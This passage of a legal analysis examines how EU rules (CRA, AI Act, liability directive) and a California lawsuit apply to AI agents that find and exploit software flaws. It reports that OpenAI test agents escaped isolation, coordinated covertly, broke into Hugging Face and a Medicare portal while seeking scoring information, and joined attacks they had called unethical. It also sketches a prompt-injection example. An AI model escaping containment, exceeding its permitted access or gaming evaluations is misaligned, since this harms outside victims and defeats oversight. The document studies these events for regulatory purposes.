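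| Final report | 14 days after a fix or workaround is available | One month after the 72-hour report |

The final report on an exploited vulnerability is due within 14 days of a fix or workaround becoming available, so it has no fixed date. In the meantime, the authorities can ask for interim reports.

Makers file reports on the Single Reporting Platform, a website run by ENISA. Each report goes to a national computer security incident response team (CSIRT), usually in the country where the maker makes its security decisions, and normally to ENISA at the same time. The CSIRT forwards the report to CSIRTs in other countries where the product is available. The maker must also inform affected users, and the CSIRT may do so if the maker is too slow.

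A CSIRT can delay passing on a report in exceptional circumstances, for instance while the maker and a researcher are still coordinating disclosure of the flaw. In rarer cases, ENISA at first receives only an outline. The maker can ask for this if, for example, it knows of attacks in only one country, or if wider sharing would create an imminent high risk.

In *CRA vulnerability reporting with Daniel Thompson*, the podcast host Josh Bressers (2026) strongly opposes keeping exploited flaws quiet, arguing that users can act on workarounds and signs of intrusion even when no fix exists. This is a good argument for informing users, but the delays in Article 16 concern sharing between authorities and do not suspend the maker's duty to inform users. A bigger weakness in the rules is that this duty has no deadline in hours or days.

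The platform is still basic. Bressers's guest Daniel Thompson, who runs a software company, describes a web form with thirty fields. Makers cannot connect their own systems to it, although ENISA's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) mentions this as a possible later feature. The platform currently sets the deadline for the 72-hour report at 48 hours after the early warning. If a maker sends its warning five hours after becoming aware, the platform marks the next report as overdue at hour 53. ENISA plans to calculate the deadline from when the maker became aware.

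ENISA upgraded the platform on 20 October, according to its *Single Reporting Platform (SRP)* page, but does not seem to have published how many reports it has received. Its first report on trends is due by September 2028.

### How many reports to expect

Mayoral-Vilches predicts that constant automated attacks will make the reporting trigger catch too much or too little. The trigger seems unlikely to catch too much, because probing a device does not count as exploiting it and ENISA asks for only one notification per exploited flaw. If criminals use one flaw to break into 10,000 cameras, the camera maker files one report.

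Exploited flaws are also fairly rare. In the largest dataset that Mayoral-Vilches uses, the highest number for any year is 620, in 2024. Even ten times as many would mean about 17 a day across all makers worldwide. Flaws in shared components could multiply the number of reports, because hundreds of products may contain the same library, but a web form could probably handle them.

Missed attacks are a more serious worry. Makers learn about attacks from customers, researchers or their own monitoring, and they may never learn of an agent that breaks in and leaves few traces. The reporting deadline starts only when the maker becomes aware of an attack, so a maker that does not look for attacks may never have to report one. Under Article 17(4), a notification does not in itself increase the maker's liability, which removes one reason for silence. But the CRA does not clearly require makers to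 search for attacks on products in customers' hands.

One break-in can also require reports under other laws, such as those on personal data and the security of important organisations. Addleshaw Goddard notes that these regimes have different thresholds and recipients, and only superficially similar deadlines. A small maker might spend the first day after an attack working out where to report it.

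The platform does not yet accept voluntary reports. If an outside researcher's agent finds forty flaws that nobody has exploited, the researcher has to contact the makers or a national CSIRT directly. For now, therefore, most flaws that AI agents discover will not pass through the platform.

### When the exploited product is an agent

Suppose an attacker hides an instruction in a public software project, and a coding agent that reads the project sends its user's saved passwords to the attacker. The agent's maker has 24 hours after learning of this to send an early warning, but it is less clear what the exploited vulnerability is.

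It would be sensible to count everything that one repair can close as one flaw, which in this example would be the agent's unrestricted access to saved passwords. The CVE system of public flaw records counts in much the same way, with separate entries for flaws that makers can fix independently. If the flaw were defined more broadly, as the model's general tendency to follow planted instructions, one report would cover every later attack of this kind and authorities would learn very little. Counting every successful wording as a separate flaw would mean that an attacking agent could produce hundreds of reportable flaws in a week.

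The 14-day deadline for the final report raises a similar problem. A filter that blocks the attacker's exact wording would probably count as a workaround, so the 14 days would begin. The maker could then send its final report and close the case, even though a slightly different instruction might still work.

### How fast attackers move

Mayoral-Vilches takes his main evidence on the speed of exploitation from the Zero Day Clock, a website that compares when each of 3,549 flaws became public with when an exploit for it first appeared. The median time to exploit was 771 days for flaws from 2018, 68 days for 2021, 5.3 days for 2023 and zero for 2025. Over the same period, the share of flaws with an exploit on or before the day of disclosure rose from 19% to 54%.

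Despite the median of zero, a quick patch could still protect many users, because 42% of the flaws in the same data had no exploit within 24 hours of disclosure. For the 54%, even an instant response to the disclosure would have come too late. Users of that software would have been safer only if the maker had found the flaw earlier, which AI agents may help with.

The series has several weaknesses, most of which Mayoral-Vilches discusses. It includes only flaws that have an exploit, and attackers use fewer than 1% of all published flaws, down from about 1.5%. The data therefore measure how quickly attackers exploit flaws but do not measure how often they do so. The dates are also imprecise. Some sources record the publication of an exploit program, which a researcher may have written, and others record real attacks. Rounding to whole days turns a gap of several hours into zero.

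Recent years also look faster than they are, because slow attacks on recent flaws have not happened yet. Suppose attackers exploit 100 of the flaws disclosed in a certain year, 40 on the first day and 60 after three years. After 18 months, the median time to exploitation is zero, because only the 40 fast attacks have happened. After five years, it is three years. This effect could exaggerate the speed for 2025, but it can hardly explain the drop to 68 days for 2021, since attackers have had about five years to exploit those flaws.

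The median had already fallen by more than 99% by 2023, before capable agents existed, so agents cannot be the main cause. The exponential curve that the Zero Day Clock fits to its data is also a poor predictor, because it does not reach a median of one day until 2028, three years after the observed median reached zero.

Mayoral-Vilches repeated the analysis with the EU's own vulnerability database, where the median fell from 202 days for flaws published in 2021 to 24 for 2022 and 5 for 2023. He points out that this is barely a second source, because 1,628 of the 1,632 flaws also appear in CISA's catalogue of exploited flaws. The 202-day figure is also doubtful because CISA opened its catalogue in November 2021, so a flaw that attackers used in January of that year could enter it only ten months later. The fall from 24 days to 5 is more reliable, but it covers only two years.

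The overall trend is probably real, since it appears under two ways of dating exploits. Agents could shorten the time further without finding any new flaws. Mayoral-Vilches cites a 2025 study of open-source software in which the median gap between a patch and the disclosure of the flaw was 36 days. During those weeks anybody can read the changed code. An agent could check every one of thousands of routine changes for a security fix, while a human attacker would have to guess which ones to examine.

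### Whether scores still show what to fix first

Makers with more flaws than they have time to repair must decide which to repair first, a process security teams call triage. Two public scores are supposed to help. CVSS rates the severity of a flaw from 0 to 10, and EPSS estimates the probability that attackers will exploit it within the next 30 days.

Mayoral-Vilches concludes from the EU data that both scores now fail. Attackers took longer to exploit the flaws that EPSS rated as riskiest, and nearly half of the flaws they exploited fastest had low scores. Attackers began exploiting flaws from 2024 to 2026 within 3 to 11 days in every severity band, so repairing the critical ones first gains little time.

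This test cannot show that EPSS fails, because it includes only exploited flaws. EPSS is meant to separate the few flaws that attackers will exploit from the many they will not. Suppose attackers exploit 100 out of 10,000 flaws, and 500 flaws have high scores, including 60 of the 100. Attackers then exploit 12% of the high-scoring flaws and about 0.4% of the others, so a maker that starts with the high-scoring flaws does far better than one that picks at random. A test of only the 100 exploited flaws would still find that 40 had low scores.

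The surprising link between high EPSS scores and slower attacks may also be an artifact of the data. Older flaws have had more time to build up the evidence that raises their scores, and attacks on them look slow because the CISA catalogue started late.

A severity score measures how much damage a flaw could do, but it seems to be a poor guide to how soon attackers will use the flaw. A maker should therefore also ask whether an attacker can reach the flaw in the product as shipped. Agents can help by trying to exploit it in a test copy. A working exploit shows that an attacker can reach the flaw, but a failed attempt does not prove that the product is safe.

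### What agents can find and repair

Evidence on agents' abilities quickly becomes outdated. In a 2024 experiment, a GPT-4 agent exploited 87% of 15 known flaws when it had their published descriptions, but only 7% without them. In August 2025, the finalists in a contest run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, found 86% of the flaws the organisers had planted. They also found 18 real, previously unknown flaws in 54 million lines of code, at about $152 per task.

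By April 2026 Anthropic considered its model Claude Mythos Preview so capable at hacking that it held back a general release. Instead it gave selected organisations access to secure their own software, in a programme called Project Glasswing. The research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) and found a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but the practical gain in finding them was unclear.

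A model that finds more flaws makes the maker's repair queue longer. More of those repairs become urgent when models get better at exploiting known flaws, because flaws that makers had set aside as impractical to attack may become exploitable. The CRA bars makers from selling products with known exploitable flaws, so a flaw that a maker had tolerated could become a reason to stop sales.

Project Glasswing gave its participants a short head start. On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. A large software company can repair many flaws in two months, but a small camera maker outside the programme probably gained little unless it used software that a participant had repaired. The programme's value also depends on how many of the flaws were fixed by patches that reached users, and there is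 little public evidence on this.

AI can write fixes too. According to DARPA, the teams in its 2025 contest patched 43 of the 54 planted flaws they found and supplied fixes for 11 of the 18 real ones. But a patch can pass its tests and still leave part of the flaw open. Agents that researchers ran on CyberGym, a collection of 1,507 known flaws, found 18 incomplete earlier patches and 34 previously unknown flaws.

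The trials that favour defenders most are the attack-and-defence contests by Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, but the defenders' lead (54.3% against 28.3%) vanished under stricter criteria. The two percentages also measure different things. The first is the share of flaws that defenders patched, and the second is the share of cases in which attackers got in. Even if defenders patch half the flaws, an attacker may need only one of those that remain.

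In these contests, a patch takes effect on one machine as soon as the agent writes it. A product maker has to check that the patch doesn't break anything for thousands of customers, release it and wait for them to install it. The contests are therefore better evidence that agents can write patches than that makers can deliver them in time.

### Maintainers and public databases

Many products contain open-source components maintained by volunteers, and agents have already made the volunteers' work harder. Daniel Stenberg, who leads development of curl, a data-transfer program used in a huge number of devices, ended the project's cash rewards for reported flaws in January 2026 after receiving large numbers of worthless AI-written reports. Only about one report in twenty during 2025 described a real flaw. If checking a report takes half an hour, a volunteer spends ten hours to find one real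 flaw.

Better models should produce fewer worthless reports, but real flaws take maintainers more work than false ones. The CRA could add to that work. A maker that finds a flaw in a component must report it to the maintainer and share any fix it has developed (Article 13(6)), but does not have to check first whether somebody else has reported it. If fifty makers run similar agents on the same library, its maintainer may receive fifty reports of one flaw and several competing fixes. Shared fixes still help projects that used to receive only complaints, if the maintainer has time to review them.

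Public vulnerability databases were under strain before AI agents added much to their workload. The US National Vulnerability Database, which adds severity scores and lists of affected products to CVE records, fell thousands of entries behind in 2024. In April 2025 the US government contract for running the CVE system nearly expired before CISA extended it.

Europe cannot easily replace these sources yet, because almost every exploited flaw in its own database comes from CISA's catalogue. The reporting duty may gradually change this. Once a fix or workaround is available, ENISA must add to the EU database any publicly known flaw that a maker has reported. But ENISA needs the maker's agreement, so the database will depend partly on companies' willingness to have their flaws listed.

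### An illustrative repair queue

Whether repairs can keep up with discoveries depends on which steps agents speed up. In an illustrative example, a maker of home routers learns of 10 real flaws a month. Each takes 10 hours of staff time, 4 to write the fix and 6 to review, test and release it. The team has 120 hours a month, enough for 12 repairs. If flaws arrive at random and repair times vary, a standard queueing formula gives an average time from discovery to repair of 1/(12 − 10) months, or about 15 days. If agents then triple discoveries to 30 a month and each repair still takes 10 hours, the backlog grows by 18 flaws a month.

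| Situation | Flaws found per month | Repairs possible per month | Unrepaired flaws after a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before agents | 10 | 12 | About 5 |
| Agents find flaws, people repair them | 30 | 12 | About 216 |
| Agents also write the fixes | 30 | 20 | About 120 |
| Agents make every step three times as fast | 30 | 36 | About 5 |

If agents speed up the whole repair process as much as they speed up discovery, the average time to repair falls to about 5 days and customers are better off than before. If agents only write the fixes, each one still takes 6 hours to review, test and release, which limits the team to 20 repairs a month, and the queue keeps growing. The outcome therefore depends on how much of the review and testing a maker can safely automate.

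A growing repair queue is not necessarily illegal, because the CRA ties the repair duty to risk. Suppose attackers could reach only 6 of the 30 new flaws found each month in the router as shipped, and the team repairs those first. With room for 20 repairs a month, the reachable flaws wait about two days on average, while less serious ones pile up. This is why Mayoral-Vilches thinks risk-based handling will come under strain but still work. But if the team wrongly classifies one reachable flaw in ten as harmless, about seven dangerous flaws a year will be left among the less serious ones.

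The queue may also stop growing, because a product contains a limited number of flaws. If the router has 300 and agents find 30 a month, they will find them all in ten months. A team that repairs 20 a month will then have 100 left, which it can finish in another five months. This calculation assumes that the router's software rarely changes. A coding agent with a new release every week keeps gaining new flaws, so its maker may never catch up unless it also writes safer code or releases new features less often.

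Even a quick repair protects only the customers who install it. From December 2027 the CRA will require automatic security updates by default where applicable, which should help owners of cameras and routers who never check for updates. A factory robot is harder to update because its owner may have to repeat safety checks before installing new software. The robot could remain open to attack for months after its maker has met the duty to repair without delay.

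## Who answers when an agent breaks into another system

The duties to report and repair flaws assume that a criminal attacks a product and that its maker finds out. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face without being told to. Most of the facts are public, but legal responsibility is much harder to determine.

### The Hugging Face break-in

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking exercises in which an agent has to break into a piece of software and bring back a hidden code as proof. Companies run such tests to learn what a model can do before they choose its safeguards. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents therefore had fewer safeguards than the versions customers use. An internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release drove most of the activity, but agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol also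 took part.

OpenAI meant the agents to work separately and without internet access. By 8 July some had found a way to leave messages for one another on an internal server and to get online through it. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, counted about 1,200 agents on this message board, about 700 of which joined the attack. (Wijk and Cotra work at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.) Between 10 and 12 July the agents entered Hugging Face's systems, using previously unknown flaws and login details they had found on the public internet. They gained administrator-level control of several groups of servers and copied a limited amount of private data. By 19 July they also had full control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters.

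OpenAI had several chances to stop the Hugging Face breach. In late May one of its teams saw an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that a monitoring tool raised an alarm on 27 June and that the staff on duty let the test continue. In early July the agents' activity crashed the internal server. The security team closed the route it knew about, rebuilt the server and let the tests resume, but the people leading the response did not understand that agents had been cooperating.

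Accounts differ on how OpenAI learned of the break-in. OpenAI says that its own security alert on 19 July led investigators to the link with Hugging Face the next day, and that it then told Hugging Face. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that, by OpenAI's own account, the company learned of the break-in only when Hugging Face got in touch. Even by OpenAI's version, its monitoring detected the break-in more than a week late.

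### Why the agents did it

Of the 898 exercises, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and some of them may have been impossible. These 198 made up 93% of the exercises that agents discussed on the message board. The agents soon found a shortcut to the hidden codes, but they assumed in their written reasoning that the scoring program would also check how they had obtained them. They looked for information about that program, and Hugging Face seemed a likely place to find it. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents wanted to learn how the scoring worked more than they wanted to steal answers. OpenAI's version of the scoring program did not check how agents obtained the codes, so they gained nothing from the break-in.

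Hugging Face's own investigation supports this. One of its employees told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". But many agents wrote that the attack was outside their task or unethical and then joined in, because it would help the group or because another agent had told them to go ahead. More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during the attack joined it quickly, while a few refused.

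This evidence is fairly good but limited. The three investigators took no payment and saw more than a thousand unredacted transcripts. However, they spent six days at OpenAI and read transcripts from a period that OpenAI had chosen, 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their report, though they say they noted any important removals. What a model writes while it works is also an imperfect guide to why it acts.

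### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI found that its agents had learned to cheat on tasks, rarely gave up on impossible ones, communicated without permission and adopted goals from one another. It also found that it had not applied the protections it uses for customers. When it later repeated the exercises with those protections, the agents' tendency to attack infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold. OpenAI calculated that the monitoring it had in place by late August, which reads the models' written reasoning, would have alerted its security team more than a day before agents entered Hugging Face.

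Since the incident, OpenAI has isolated its test environments more strictly and limited their internet access. It requires monitoring when models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools in training or tests. If staff receive a severe alert and cannot show within 30 minutes that it is false, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI also paused some training, and its largest planned run was still on hold in late August. OpenAI is teaching models to stop or ask for help when a task looks impossible.

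The hundredfold figure comes from OpenAI's own tests of a problem it already understood, so it probably overstates how well the protections would work against a new one. It still matters legally because, if protections OpenAI already had would have made the attack far less likely, a court could reasonably ask why the company left them off.

### The Medicare portal and the late warning

Besides Hugging Face, another victim was Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. An OpenAI agent breached one of its data portals in June, but the government did not learn of it until September, according to *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, November 2026). OpenAI had published its long account of the Hugging Face case before the government learned of the Medicare breach. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely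 unacceptable".

California's complaint refers more generally to foreign government databases holding sensitive health information. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* that OpenAI has also warned dozens of other organisations that its agents had entered their systems, and that some agents reached employees' names, birth dates and addresses.

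The delay matters because a victim who doesn't know about a break-in can't change passwords or warn the people affected. Product law does little to prevent such delays. The CRA places its reporting duty on the maker of the product that was broken into and doesn't require the company running the attacking agent to tell the victim.

### The Cyber Resilience Act

The CRA's reporting duty began on 11 September, so nobody had to report the July flaws under it at the time.

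| Question | Answer | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Was the internal research model a product on the market? | No, because OpenAI had supplied it to nobody | The Act's text |
| Whose vulnerabilities were they? | They belonged to the makers of the software the agents broke through | The Act's text |
| Is an agent without a criminal user a malicious actor? | Probably, for the purpose of reporting | Interpretation |
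| Would the maker of the flawed software have to report? | Yes, if the agent counts as a malicious actor | Interpretation |
| Would Hugging Face have to report? | Probably not for its website, but perhaps for software that it publishes | Interpretation |
| Would OpenAI have to report as the operator of the agents? | No | The Act's text |
| Would OpenAI have to report as a maker whose own systems agents had entered? | Only if the intrusion endangered software that it supplies | Interpretation |

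One of the flawed programs was Artifactory, which companies use to store and distribute software packages. JFrog makes it and sells it to other companies to run themselves, so the CRA clearly covers it if JFrog supplies it in the EU. OpenAI was only a customer, and customers have no duty to report flaws, though OpenAI did tell JFrog about one. If the agents had used such a flaw this December, JFrog's duty to report it would depend on the meaning of "malicious actor", which the Act does not define.

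A narrow reading of the phrase requires someone who wants to do harm. OpenAI says that its models had no malicious intent, and "actor" suggests a person or a group. Recital 68 offers some support for this reading because it exempts flaws that people discover without malicious intent, through good-faith testing meant to make the system's owner and users safer.

But the recital seems a better argument for the broader reading. Its exemption has two parts, and breaking into a stranger's servers to learn how a test is scored does nothing for the stranger's safety. OpenAI was testing its own models in good faith, but it had no permission to test Hugging Face. The purpose of the reporting duty also favours this reading, since criminals can also use a flaw that an agent used in a real attack. And a maker usually can't tell within 24 hours whether an intruder is a criminal, a criminal's agent or an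 agent that no person directed. If reporting depended on the answer, makers could delay while they investigated the intruder's motives. The most workable test would be whether the intruder acted without permission and outside good-faith research, and the Commission could set out this test in its guidance without amending the Act.

The CRA probably doesn't cover Hugging Face's website, which customers use remotely. But Hugging Face also publishes free software that developers install, and the CRA may cover some of it as commercially supplied. OpenAI reports that the agents collected credentials for Hugging Face's code repositories. If those credentials allowed someone to alter software that Hugging Face supplies, Hugging Face would probably have to file a report even on the narrow reading of "malicious actor", because the duty to report severe incidents (Article 14(5)) does not require one.

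The same rule could apply to OpenAI, which supplies software that customers install. Its agents gained administrator access to important internal systems, including, according to Stanciuc, the one that stores passwords and keys. OpenAI says the events did not affect customer data or the way its products work. But the rule also covers intrusions that could have affected them, so whether it applies depends on whether those keys gave access to the systems OpenAI uses to release software.

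Even on the broadest reading of the CRA, the authorities would learn about the flaws that the agents used, but nobody would have to explain why the agents were on the internet.

### The AI Act and the research exemption

The EU's AI Act addresses that question more directly because it regulates general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of tasks and which other companies build into their products. Article 55 adds duties for the most capable of these, which the Act calls models with systemic risk. Their providers must evaluate them, reduce serious risks, protect them against theft and report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office. OpenAI has also signed a voluntary code of practice that calls for a first report within five days of a serious cybersecurity breach.

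The dispute is whether these duties apply to a model that a company is still testing. Some lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption covers such tests, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (October 2026). They have a good case, because Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a model is placed on the market, and the definition of a general-purpose model in Article 3(63) leaves out models used for such work before release. OpenAI did not intend to release the model that did most of the damage.

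The other side can first point to GPT-5.6 Sol, whose agents reproduced one of the break-in methods and copied private test data into a public collection. The exemption ends when a model is released, so it does not cover tests of GPT-5.6 Sol if OpenAI had already placed that model on the EU market by July.

Article 55 also requires providers to reduce systemic risks that may stem from a model's development, sale or use. This would make little sense if everything that happened during development were exempt. Defenders of the exemption can reply that Article 55 applies only to models that are eventually released. The Commission's 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models weaken that reply somewhat. Under them, a model's life begins with its main training run, and later versions that its provider develops from that run belong to the same model. If the internal model and a released one came from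 the same main training run, the Commission could treat the break-in as a failure in the development of a model already on the market. OpenAI has described the internal model only as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, which does not establish whether it shares a training run with a released model.

Another argument for applying the Act, based on the last sentence of Article 2(8), probably fails. That sentence keeps testing in real-world conditions inside the Act, and the agents did end up in such conditions. But the Act defines this testing as a temporary test of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory, which describes a planned trial rather than an accidental escape.

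Even if the duties apply, the break-in has to count as a serious incident. The Act's definition includes serious harm to property and breaches of EU rules that protect fundamental rights. Copying test data from a company fits that definition poorly, but exposing employees' birth dates and addresses could fit better if any of them were in the EU.

By mid-October the Commission had reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models, after both had disclosed that agents had got out of test environments. On 4 December Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission plans to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as this month. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The providers' duties had applied for almost a year when the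 agents broke into Hugging Face, but the Commission could not issue fines until three weeks later. OpenAI could therefore argue that a fine for the break-in would be retroactive. The Commission would have a stronger case if it examined how OpenAI has tested its models since August.

### California against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group in San Francisco. He had subpoenaed the company in September and alleges that it replied mostly with public information and redacted documents. According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

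The state mainly alleges that OpenAI's testing is a public nuisance and that the company broke California's Unfair Competition Law. A public nuisance in California is roughly a harmful interference with the rights of a whole community or a considerable number of people. The Unfair Competition Law bans unlawful, unfair or deceptive business practices, and the state says OpenAI broke it by assuring the public that it tested its models under strict control. Florida took a different approach in an earlier suit about ChatGPT, which makes ten claims, including two for product liability, according to The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI*.

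In the Hugging Face case, California's nuisance claim has clear advantages over product liability, which normally requires a defect in a product that somebody supplied. OpenAI had not supplied the internal model to anyone, and it is hard to say what would count as a defect in an experimental model that OpenAI was testing to see how well it could hack. A nuisance claim requires neither a supplied product nor a defect. For example, a factory that lets chemicals leak into a river can be liable even if it has never sold anything. *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'* (Barmann, 2026) reports that Bonta made a similar point at a press conference, saying that companies should not build or test things that can hurt people without proper safeguards, "whether it's a car or a toy".

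Bonta still has to connect OpenAI's choices to the harm, so he argues that the attack was foreseeable. He alleges that OpenAI knew its models could be destructive and deceptive, deliberately removed safeguards, and then ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped. The warnings in May and June support his argument. A court can find a kind of harm foreseeable even if its details are new, so OpenAI's description of the event as an "unprecedented cyber incident" helps the company only a little.

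Critics have long objected to nuisance suits against companies. *Public Nuisance at the Crossroads* (2013) describes how lawyers repeatedly reworked the claim to avoid precedents protecting makers of lawful products. These suits have had mixed results. In 2017, a California appeals court upheld a nuisance ruling against former makers of lead paint because they had promoted it for home use while knowing the danger. In 2024, a federal judge in California let only part of the school districts' nuisance claims against social media companies proceed (US District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants’ Motion to Dismiss*, 2024).

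The usual objection is weaker here because OpenAI was running the agents itself, on its own computers, when they attacked, whereas a paint company no longer controls its paint once a customer takes it home. In this respect the case is closer to the leaking factory than to the paint suits. It is harder to say whether a risk to everyone with an internet connection counts as an interference with public rights before it has harmed many people. The other incidents are important here because they let the state describe a continuing danger rather than a single past attack.

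California wants a court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them. It also wants civil penalties of $2,500 per violation, so the total depends on what the court counts as a violation. Counting 80 losses of control would bring it to $200,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI, while counting each of a million Californians who relied on misleading safety promises would bring it to $2.5 billion. Barmann reports that the state also wants damages, but the complaint's title lists only an order to end the nuisance, an injunction, civil penalties and other equitable relief. Hugging Face would therefore probably get nothing from a state victory and would have to bring its own claim to recover its costs.

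OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit appears to single the company out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. In the statement, quoted at length by Boone (2026) in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, he also pointed to the reports OpenAI has published, its stronger safeguards and its cooperation with Bonta's office. His claim about other labs has some support, since METR has documented dozens of incidents across the major AI companies, according to The Decoder's *METR urges independent root cause investigations into AI agent misbehavior*. Showing that competitors have the same problem is not much of a legal defence, but it could help OpenAI argue that its precautions were normal for the industry at the time.

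As of early December, no court appears to have ruled on any part of the case, and OpenAI has responded only in public statements. A defendant in California normally has 30 days after receiving the complaint to respond, so OpenAI is unlikely to file a formal answer or a request to dismiss the case before mid-December.

### Regulating conduct or extending product rules

In his suit, Bonta treats the break-in as a matter of company conduct. On this view, the law should regulate anyone who runs powerful agents, whether or not they sell them. The facts mostly support this view. OpenAI ran the tests with reduced protections, staff let them continue after an alarm, and the company restarted them before it understood what had gone wrong. A certificate for the model would not have prevented any of these decisions. METR also focuses on conduct, proposing that AI companies log such incidents systematically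 and submit the worst ones to deeper investigation, ideally by independent researchers.

The weakness of conduct rules is that somebody has to decide what careful testing means. A company can't measure how dangerous a model is if it always tests with every safeguard on, so a court that treated reducing safeguards as careless in itself could discourage the tests that reveal the danger. Courts should instead ask whether the company strengthened containment and monitoring when it removed the model's own safeguards. Lawsuits also come late, and a state's lawyers may spend months arguing about documents before they learn what happened.

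Others would extend product rules to unreleased systems. Kim van Sparrentak's proposal to the European Parliament moves toward this with a liability law that covers testing and development. The AI Act offers a possible starting point, because under it a company can put an AI system "into service" for its own use without selling it. Lawmakers could apply some of the CRA's duties from that point, such as a written risk assessment, activity logs and fixed reporting deadlines. An authority could then demand the documents before an accident, and a company could not avoid the rules by keeping its most capable model in-house.

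But much of product law would fit research models badly. It assumes that the maker has decided what the product is for, while a laboratory trains a research model partly to find out what it can do. The model may change every day, and it has no buyer who needs a CE mark. The CRA's ban on known exploitable vulnerabilities would make no sense for a model whose safeguards a company has deliberately removed for a test. The EU also exempted research so that scientists could experiment without first proving compliance, and extending the law broadly could burden a university laboratory as much as OpenAI.

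Legislators could limit the new duties to agents that can break into other systems, regardless of who runs them or why. The duties to contain agents, log what they do and tell victims quickly seem worth carrying over from the existing rules. The duty to tell victims is probably the easiest to write and would have made the clearest difference in Australia, because the deadline could start when a company learns that its agent has entered someone else's system, regardless of any sale, defect or motive.

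Ordinary product rules still matter for the software that agents exploit. The agents got out through flaws in Artifactory and got into Hugging Face through flaws in its systems. Better-secured software would have stopped some of them, even though nobody had controlled them properly.

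## Whether the new EU liability rules reach harm from learning software

California could win its case against OpenAI without any victim receiving compensation. In the EU, the revised Product Liability Directive (PLD) will soon let people harmed by an agent claim compensation for some kinds of damage without proving that anyone was careless. The 1985 law it replaces did not mention software, so lawyers disagreed about whether software counted as a product.

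*Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) applies to products that a company first sells or first uses commercially after 8 December 2026. The original date was 9 December, but the EU corrected it in May 2026 because the old law covers only products from before 9 December, so neither law would have covered products first sold on that day.

The directive deals with changes after sale better than the Cyber Resilience Act (CRA) does, but its coverage of the kinds of loss that agents usually cause is much more limited.

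### Which agents and which companies

Article 4 of the European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) lists software as a product. Under recital 13, part of the directive's explanatory text, this applies whether the software runs on the user's device or on the supplier's servers. An agent that customers use only through a website is mostly outside the CRA, but it is a product under the directive.

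Information is not a product, so the directive does not cover the content of an e-book. This makes an agent that gives advice a harder case than one that acts. If an agent tells a user to take a dangerous dose of a medicine, the company could argue that the answer was only information. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice ruled, under the old law, that wrong health advice in a column did not make the newspaper a defective product. But the agent's user probably has the better argument, because the user did not buy a fixed text and the recitals treat AI systems as software that can cause damage "through its execution".

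The manufacturer is liable first. This includes both the company that develops the agent and, as ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) points out, a company that sells somebody else's agent under its own brand. The maker of a defective component is liable too, and a component can be intangible. A rented language model seems to qualify when the agent's maker builds it in, although under the CRA the same model can fall outside the regulated product. A victim could then sue either the agent's maker or the model's supplier for the full amount. The supplier can defend itself by showing that the fault lay in the agent's design, and would probably try this after most accidents.

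If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the victim can also claim against its importer or authorised representative. An agent that people download directly from a small American company may have neither. The victim would then have to enforce a judgment in the United States.

The directive may reach some agents that nobody has sold. A company that develops a product for its own use can count as a manufacturer, and the rules also apply from a product's first commercial use in the EU. Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*, argues that tools a business keeps in-house fall outside the new law because they never reach the market. That seems too optimistic for a tool that can hurt outsiders. If a delivery firm in Lyon builds an agent to steer its own robots and a robot injures a pedestrian, the firm would probably count as a manufacturer. The directive is less likely to cover OpenAI's test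 agents, because the first use has to happen in the EU and a test may not count as commercial use.

### When a learning agent is defective

Under Article 7, a product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect or than the law requires. Courts ask what the public at large may expect, so a maker can be as careful as possible and still lose. They have to consider all the circumstances, and Article 7 names several that matter for agents:

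- the effect of any ability to keep learning or acquire new features after sale;
- the foreseeable effect of other products that people will use with it;
- safety-relevant cybersecurity requirements;
- the moment when the product left the maker's control, if that was later than the sale.

Under recital 32, which covers behavioural drift almost directly, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm this behaviour causes. The company behind the agent that stopped asking for permission could not avoid liability by arguing that the agent had developed this behaviour on its own. Warnings would not protect the company either, since recital 31 rules out avoiding liability by listing every conceivable side effect.

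The directive's test does not set how often an agent may fail. Suppose an agent deletes the wrong file once in 100,000 requests, and people tidying their own computers do so once in 10,000. The agent makes this mistake a tenth as often, but the directive does not settle whether a court should compare it with people, with other agents or with a product that never makes it. Courts may find it easier to look at the design and ask why the agent could delete files permanently without a confirmation or a recycle bin.

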